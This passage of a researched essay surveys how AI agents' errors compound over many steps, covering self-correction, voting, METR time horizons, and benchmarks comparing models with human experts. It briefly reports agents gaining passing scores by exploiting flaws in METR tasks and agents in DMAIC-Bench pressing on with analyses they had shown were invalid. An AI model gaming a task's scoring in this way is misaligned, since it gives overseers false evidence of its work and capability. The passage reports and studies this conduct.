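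The checker in the table has a repair rate of 80%. Its damage rate is 0.5%, because it flags 5% of correct steps and the worker spoils a tenth of those. The break-even step accuracy is therefore 99.4%, which lies between the table's two columns.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if a model revises its answers repeatedly and the two rates stay the same in every round, its accuracy approaches the break-even value from any starting point. With rates of 40% and 5%, a score of 80% would rise to 84%, 86% and 87% in three rounds, and a score of 95% would fall to 92%, 91% and 90%. Later rounds change accuracy in the same direction as the first, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

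Yang and colleagues tested this on eight models and eight sets of questions. They used the rates from a single round of revision to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions were close. But the tasks were fairly short, and the models saw only their latest answer each time. In a longer review loop, the repair rate could fall because the errors that survive the early rounds may be the ones the model cannot fix.

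The limit is 100% only if a check never leads to damage, because each round then removes some errors and adds none. With a repair rate of 40%, an error rate of 20% would fall to 12%, then 7%, then 4%. A reliable mechanical check can come close to this if the model revises only the work that fails the check.

### Votes and second reviewers

Another way to reduce errors is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each of three answers has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. With five answers, it is right 99.1% of the time.

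Voting works only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If there are two possible answers and each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time. This matters even for a model with high average accuracy, because some questions may be much harder for it than others. Suppose a model always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and random errors on the rest bring its accuracy down to 90%. Three votes would raise its accuracy to 94%, and no number of votes could raise it above 95%.

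In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models solve a puzzle called Checkers Jumping one move at a time. The models almost never made mistakes on most moves, but they were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Extra votes on those moves only confirmed the wrong answer. Having the model plan several moves ahead worked better, since a bad move could then lead to a visible contradiction that the model could correct. Different models made mistakes on different moves, so combining votes from several models might also help.

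Arbuzov and colleagues make a related distinction between missing knowledge and slips in reasoning. A model that lacks a fact will tend to make the same error in every sample, so voting can't help. If it slips in its reasoning, other samples may well avoid the mistake.

Reviewers who work one after another can also share blind spots. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80 of 100 errors if they worked alone. The first leaves 20 errors, and if the second catches 80% of those, four remain. But the errors that the first reviewer missed are probably harder to catch than average. The second might catch 72 of the 80 errors that the first caught, and only eight of the 20 that the first missed. The second reviewer's overall catch rate would still be 80%, but 12 errors would remain instead of four.

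In the 100-step task, if there are no false alarms, adding a second reviewer raises the success rate from 82% to 96% in the independent case and to 89% in the correlated case. Correlated errors therefore halve the gain from the second reviewer, from 14 percentage points to 7.

False alarms can cancel the gain from checking. Suppose both reviewers work independently, each flags 5% of correct steps, and the worker redoes every step that either flags, again spoiling a tenth of the correct ones. Together the reviewers miss only 4% of errors, but they flag almost 10% of correct steps. The success rate falls to 36%, compared with 50% for one reviewer and 37% for none.

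If the worker reworks only the steps that both reviewers flag, the success rate rises to 68%. Requiring both flags catches only 64% of errors, but correct steps are almost never flagged. If rework spoiled only 1% of the correct steps instead of 10%, it would be better to rework every step that either reviewer flags. Before adding a reviewer, a team needs to know how often rework spoils the correct steps that the reviewer flags.

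A model's check of its own work is especially doubtful as a second review. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models tested failed to correct errors in their own output even when they could correct the same kind of error from another source.

### Which assumptions matter, and how to test them

The assumption that matters most for long tasks is that errors cannot be repaired later. In the example of the broken program, dropping this assumption raised the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to about 95%. Researchers can test the assumption by planting an error early in a task and counting how often the agent has fixed it by the end.

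Whether errors are independent matters almost as much, and dependence can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose the average step accuracy is 99%, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks, where the agent gets 10% of steps wrong. About 90% of 100-step tasks would then succeed. If instead every task had 98 steps that the agent always got right and two that it got right half of the time, the average step accuracy would still be 99%, but only 25% of tasks would succeed. The average alone cannot distinguish these cases from the standard one, in which 37% succeed. Scoring whole tasks as well as steps shows whether the task success rate differs from p^t. Running the same tasks repeatedly then shows whether the same ones keep failing.

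Researchers can test whether step accuracy is constant by comparing early steps with late ones. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, step accuracy declined as the task went on.

Researchers can test whether two reviewers miss errors independently by planting known errors and counting how many both miss. If each reviewer misses 20% and their misses are independent, both should miss about 4%. This test is much harder in ordinary work, because nobody has a list of the errors that both reviewers missed.

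Measuring repair and damage rates requires a record of each answer before and after revision, because different rates can produce the same total scores. In one test Reitich cites, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths problems right at first and 183 after checking its own answers. It may have spoiled eight right answers and fixed no wrong ones, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine wrong ones. The rates are also specific to the tasks and instructions used. Reitich found that pooled rates could give poor predictions when the mix of easy and hard problems changed.

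The half-life model assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task. An analyst must make this assumption to say that an agent's hazard rises or falls within a task. METR's data cannot confirm it because METR never tested the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests experiments in which agents repeatedly attempt longer and longer portions of the same task.

High reliability is hard to test because it takes many trials. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding 300 times in a row (0.99^300). So 300 straight successes are only just enough to show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate per task is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

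## Experiments on accuracy over many steps

The p^t formula assumes that a worker is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could hardly explain a failure.

### Adding numbers one at a time

Each model was given a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "grape" is −40 and "lemon" is 5, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −23. A step counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that answered 12, −27 and −22 would have made only one error, on the second step.

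The first models tested were open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but step accuracy fell over the turns, so a forecast based on the first step would have been far too optimistic.

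The decline might have happened because the text in front of the models got longer, or because their earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To separate the two explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that it contained a chosen share of errors. When the record was entirely correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors. Since they controlled the number of errors, this further drop can't be due to hard stretches that produce several mistakes in a row.

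Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but planted errors made them less accurate too.

Reasoning largely removed the effect of earlier errors on later accuracy. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of how many earlier answers in the record were wrong, even when all of them were. One possible reason is that developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, which may make them less likely to continue a pattern. Another is that the models don't have access to their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work through each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models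 that did not reason, which fits the second explanation. Prompting those models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to verify their answers did not fully remove it.

In another experiment, the researchers gave each model a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed on lists of more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,900. These results are from 2025, and all four models now have successors.

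The researchers say that people typically improve with practice, whereas the models got worse. But they did not test any people, and someone who had to add 2,000 numbers might well get bored and careless. They also found self-conditioning in three tests of agents that were more realistic, including one on web shopping. An agent that has made several mistakes may therefore do better if it starts again from a clean summary.

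### Splitting a task into single moves

Hiding a model's earlier steps from it can keep them from lowering its accuracy on later ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that does this by giving each step to a separate agent. MAKER completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, and the shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves.

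MAKER asked for each move several times and kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, k. It also discarded answers that showed warning signs. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. A small lead is therefore enough to get very low error rates, provided that no move is too hard for the model.

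The Tower of Hanoi meets that condition. Pushkin and Abbé found that OpenAI's o4-mini erred at most 8% of the time on any move in puzzles of up to 12 disks. Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places, does not meet it because of the hard moves described earlier. If a model chooses the right move only 40% of the time, raising the required lead from three votes to ten lowers that move's chance of winning from 23% to 2%.

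Their method, LEAD, first has the model predict the next move several times and accepts the move if all the predictions agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any prediction that contradicts a move already made, and takes votes from the rest until one move leads by three votes. With LEAD, o4-mini could solve puzzles of 195 moves, but when it made each move in isolation, it failed on anything longer than 143.

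LEAD depends on the initial answers disagreeing on hard moves. If they all give the same wrong move, LEAD accepts it. Looking ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves, so doing it on every move would probably be a mistake.

On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could make several moves in one response than when each move was completely isolated. If its first move was right, the later ones usually were too. Pushkin and Abbé see this as a helpful form of self-conditioning. But they did not plant correct moves the way Sinha and colleagues planted errors, so some of the pattern may reflect easier starting positions.

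Both puzzles are unusually easy to split up because the best strategy is known and a short description of the current position is enough to work out the next move. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and banned outside tools, although they cite a report that models that fail at such puzzles can write programs to solve them. In most office work, somebody has to decide how to divide the task and what each worker needs to know, and those decisions can be wrong too.

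### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, not by the number of steps or moves. Its suite had 228 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score each task.

METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took to test the task.

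Each agent then attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and reviewers decide whether to rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons and task lengths are measured in human time. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β).

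*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that when GPT-5 came out in 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Sinha and colleagues' sums would not count as long tasks by this standard either, because ten people could each add up a tenth of the list.

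The table shows some of METR's estimates from the 228-task suite. METR published the first four when it launched the suite. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an article by a METR employee.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
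| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes after METR added, removed and corrected tasks. The estimated pace of progress also depends on the tasks, though less. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 using the original tasks, and every 131 days using the new suite. Both sets gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019.

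### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

On 8 May 2026, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimating a 50% horizon requires many tasks that the agent sometimes fails, and few such tasks were left for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% at a length beyond theirs, and a few results can move that point by many hours.

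Small decisions about the analysis then matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which had included an extra penalty term. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, says that the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12 hours. It also says that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Without this review, the longest horizons would have been too high.

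Other tests have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used public benchmarks instead of METR's tasks and did not let the model write out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Its estimated time horizon was 7.2 hours, but the interval had a lower limit of 13 minutes and no upper limit.

METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A long horizon on automatically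 scored software tasks is therefore poor evidence that models can do equally long tasks in which success is a matter of judgement.

Even among METR's software tasks, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. *How to game the METR plot* describes the assumption of a logistic curve as suspicious but does not establish how much it matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced it with a more flexible curve fitted to results from 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

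### Why nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon

A researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper estimates, in a METR note on its limits, that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contains. With fewer tasks, or very similar ones, the test might never include the kind of task the agent fails.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible because of broken software or wrong reference answers, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would appear to be zero. METR would also need many more very short tasks, since agents reach 99% only on those, and they are hard to design and time.

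An agent's 80% horizon can fall even though the agent has not got worse at anything. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so results on long tasks affect its shape on short ones. If an agent improves on tasks that it usually fails, the fitted curve can become flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon.

### What the human times leave out

METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Leaving out such attempts makes tasks, and therefore the agents' horizons, look shorter.

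The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by at most 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the horizons by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the growth rate, and the analysis could not rule this out.

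Using only successful attempts also makes people look infallible. In METR's data, people succeed less often on longer tasks, just as agents do. *Review*, a blog post about METR's original paper, notes that people failed by giving up, submitting wrong answers or running out of time after eight hours, whereas the models had no time limit. Suppose that experts finish 60% of eight-hour tasks and a model finishes 50%. The model's 50% horizon is eight hours, and its success rate is 10 percentage points below the experts'. Assuming that the experts always succeed would make the gap look like 50 points. The raw human success rate is not a fair standard either, if many of the failures had little to do with the task.

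The human times probably overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew the project. METR compares its testers to new hires or freelance contractors, who have to learn the context first, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do what an established employee does in two hours.

The results also don't carry over to every kind of work. METR's note describes a follow-up in which horizons for maths were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. The author is more confident in the long-run trend than in the horizon of any particular model. He says he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

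### Attempting the same task repeatedly

A 50% horizon could mean that an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks of that length, or that it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. METR's results for GPT-5 lie between the two. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

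The way success rates vary across tasks affects pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts at the same task. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, it would succeed three times in a row only 12.5% of the time. If it always succeeds on the easiest third of tasks, has an even chance on the middle third and always fails on the hardest third, pass^3 is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/8, or 37.5%. In that second case, pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three attempts, is 62.5%. The difference between pass@3 and pass^3 comes entirely from tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

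Rabanser and colleagues studied this kind of inconsistency in 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated airline customers, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers calculated twelve metrics:

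| Aspect of reliability | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
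| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The models became much more accurate over 24 months of releases, but an overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models coped well with failed tools, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at identifying their own wrong answers, and users need that information to decide which answers to check.

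The slow progress on consistency may partly reflect how the researchers define it. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. If a model always fails a task and its successor solves it in three runs out of five, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, although most users would consider this an improvement. The study also used only one agent design per benchmark, and other designs might give different results.

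Pass^k avoids this problem because consistent failure scores zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks in industrial data analysis. Depending on the model, agents solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 10% to 29% all three times.

In these tasks, an agent has to check whether the data are good enough before continuing. For instance, if a factory's measuring gauge is too imprecise, some later calculations are meaningless. At matched points in the work, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 cases, they correctly calculated the figure that ruled out the next analysis, then ran that analysis anyway. On tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of the 13 models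 never succeeded three times in a row.

The strict scoring counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent ignored the result in its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases in which they should have stopped or changed course. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have continued.

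## Tests that compare models with people

Tests have given different results on whether models or people make fewer mistakes. In June 2026, statisticians reported that an OpenAI model often wrote useless programs for a task that experts had done well. Four months later, physicists reported that a newer OpenAI model had solved almost all of their research problems and exposed errors in the physicists' own solutions. The newer model is more capable, but the physicists also gave it better conditions to work in.

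### A statistics contest replayed

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) reused a contest from a 2016 statistics conference. Entrants had to estimate the effect of a treatment from data without random assignment. This is hard because the people who received the treatment may already have differed from those who did not. Each entrant wrote one program, which the organisers ran on 7,700 simulated datasets. They had generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the true effect in every dataset.

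Perrett and colleagues gave the contest's instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a programming model, 20 times. Three of the resulting programs did not run, and five produced wildly wrong estimates. The worst two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, whereas statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Eight programs were about as accurate as the middling expert entries, and the other four did poorly. None matched the best experts.

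All eight better programs used an existing software package. In the nine others that ran, the model wrote the statistical method from scratch, often incorrectly. Eight of the 20 programs (40%) either did not run or were wildly wrong. With so few programs, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 22% and 61%.

The most severe errors were the easiest to notice. Anyone who tried one of the worst programs on a few datasets would probably have seen that its answers were absurd. The eight better programs produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect too rarely, and a user who did not already know the true effect could easily miss this.

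The experts had more opportunity than the model to find their mistakes. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (Dorie, Hill and colleagues, 2017) describes the original contest. The organisers announced it on 21 April and presented the first results in May, which left entrants time to test their programs on their own data. The contest had no leaderboard and did not allow repeat submissions, so entrants could not tune their programs to its data. The model apparently wrote each program in one go, since running the three broken ones even once would have revealed the problem.

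The organisers were also patient with the human entries, restarting one expert program many times when it failed to run. After the first results came out, one team improved its entry by adding a method that had worked well for someone else. The organisers then built further entries from the best features of the originals, which Perrett and colleagues present as expert work in a separate category.

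Perrett and colleagues also separated six entries that used naive or older methods from the experts' entries. Only one of the 15 methods in the original results, a simple linear model, came from the organisers, so most of the six were probably real entries. Leaving them out makes the experts look better. Some of the nine remaining entries also had serious faults. Two gave 95% intervals averaging about five and six standard deviations wide, although the typical true effect was only about 0.7.

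Still, none of the human entries, even the old-fashioned ones, was wrong by thousands of standard deviations. The experiment is good evidence that a single untested program from this model was a poor substitute for an expert's. It is much weaker evidence about what the model could have done if it had run and revised its work, and it provides no direct evidence about the model's successors. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra.

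### Fifty physics problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, let agents run programs and take up to eight hours over most problems. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics. Most extend a known calculation, for example from five dimensions to four. The researchers estimate that a leading expert would typically need a day or less for one. They turned every answer into numbers that were hard to guess, and tested each agent once with web search and once without:

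| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's error rate was 2% per problem, at an average cost of $2.33. Because each agent had only one run, the 95% interval for that rate extends to about 11%. Astra missed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. No agent found the solution, which depended partly on a play on words.

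Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had made several more mistakes. When the experts re-examined those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right every time. If "several" means at least three, at least 6% of the experts' original answers were wrong.

That is not a proper human error rate. The experts apparently rechecked only the answers that Astra disputed, so they would have missed any error an expert shared with Astra. Some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Nobody else attempted the problems, so we don't know how other physicists would have scored.

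The models differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number. Gemini and GLM applied formulas for five dimensions to a problem in four, which an expert would probably have noticed at once. Opus made subtler mistakes, such as taking starting values from a related paper instead of from the question. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, which largely explains why it did worse with web search than without. When linked problems are scored separately, one such error lowers the score several times.

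### Office work judged side by side

Much office work has no single correct answer, so in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals judge which of two pieces of work is better. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into tasks. The 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, and an average one would take a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with the human version, both unlabeled. Some could probably guess which was which, because Grok's work occasionally included its name.

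Of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders preferred its work to the professionals' or called a tie in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had overtaken the professionals by this measure. In *GDPVAL*, Arora (2025) reports a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, whereas Perrett and colleagues report 74.9%, perhaps for a different version of the model.

When ties count as successes, two equally good workers who sometimes tie will each score above 50%. If they tie in a fifth of comparisons, each scores 60%.

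Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and publishes Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, nine more than Meta's Muse Wonder Full. On the usual Elo scale, Opus would win about 51% of comparisons between the two. The ratings compare models only with one another, so they do not measure how often either would beat a professional.

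A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's losing work. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. Roughly half were "acceptable but subpar", and in the remaining 23% the new raters thought the model's work was better after all.

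GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Bad or catastrophic losses therefore made up at most about 18% of its work (61% × 29%), and catastrophic losses at most about 2%. People also produce unusable and occasionally dangerous work, but GDPval does not measure how often, because raters did not judge the professionals' work in the same way.

The instructions in GDPval are more complete than most that people receive at work. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. They did not test people on the shorter instructions. An employee who knew the firm might easily work out the missing details, but an outside professional might struggle too.

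### A recent human lead that disappeared

Until recently, people did far better than models on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out how an unfamiliar game works by playing it. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline measures how few actions a player needs to finish a level. It is only loosely related to an error rate, because a player can make several wrong moves and still finish in fewer actions than most people.

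Results like this become outdated quickly, so anyone who claims that people outperform AI at a task should name the model and the month of the test.

### Whether models and people make the same kinds of error

Two workers with the same error rate can fail on different things. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared wrong answers to puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the same series. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

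The researchers started with a program that solved a puzzle correctly. They had a language model edit a few lines of it, and kept the edited program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid as a person or an AI model had. They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers from each group, and treated it as a guess about the rule the solver had followed.

When they made mistakes, people and models both tended to adopt rules that were too simple, explained only some of the examples, or relied on the wrong feature of the puzzle. One person's answer, for example, matched a rule of choosing the rightmost object instead of the least common one. That rule fitted two of the three examples. On one half of the puzzles, programs for people's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct programs. The same procedure shortened programs for correct answers by only 5%, so it does not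 explain most of the difference.

This similarity may not extend to the errors that the method could not reproduce. The method searched only for rules close to the correct one, so it would miss stranger mistakes, and people and models may differ most in those.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found larger differences. They gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. In the 2-back test, a person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. In the Stroop test, the person names a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different colour. Some of the results were:

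| Test | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back | Ordinary non-matching letters called a match | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop | Accuracy when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop | Accuracy when word and colour conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Digit span | Accuracy on nine digits, repeated forwards | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Digit span | Accuracy on three digits, repeated backwards | 96.1% | 61.1% |

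The same conditions were harder for both groups, but a conflicting word lowered the models' accuracy by 37 percentage points and people's by only five. The digit test is the most striking because the models showed the opposite of the human pattern. Most people who can repeat nine digits can surely reverse three. A supervisor who assumed the same of one of these models would not check its weakest work.

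The models' confidence was also a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time for people and 57% of the time for models, compared with 50% expected by chance.

None of the 54 models was a frontier model, and only three reasoned before answering. People had to remember the letters and digits, while the models still had them in their input, so comparing the digit scores does not compare their memory. Larger models were not consistently closer to people, but that does not show how current frontier models would behave.

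### Which people, and under what conditions

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines for *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims that models outperform people, and they published a checklist for researchers.

Whether a model outscores people can depend on which people take the test. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI systems. Twelve junior accountants did simplified accounting tasks without AI. They scored about 37% on average, with individual scores ranging from zero to about 90%. GPT-5 scored about 69% on the same tasks, which was above the average accountant but below the best. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts.

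The average junior's score is the most relevant comparison for a firm that would otherwise give the work to a typical junior. GPT-5's lead over that average is irrelevant if the firm would use its best accountant instead. Experienced accountants might also have scored much higher than these juniors. The study covered only four well-defined tasks, so it cannot show how well either group would handle a client's disorganised records.

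People check their work less under a strict time limit, as the multipliers for time pressure in human reliability analysis imply. Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, while Opus always finished in under ten minutes. Pay could also affect how carefully people work, but none of these studies varied it. METR pays its testers to work quickly, which suits its purpose of timing tasks but may make their work less accurate than it could be.

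Tools and instructions affect models' results too. In GDPval, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Most professionals look at a document before they send it. A test that does not let a model do the same, or does not prompt it to, may measure the set-up more than the model's ability.

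Comparisons also differ in whether they compare a model with one person or many. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. Many specialists wrote the reference solutions, each in their own field, so a single physicist would score far below Astra on the whole set. But for any one problem, the fair human comparison may be the specialist, because a physicist would consult one.

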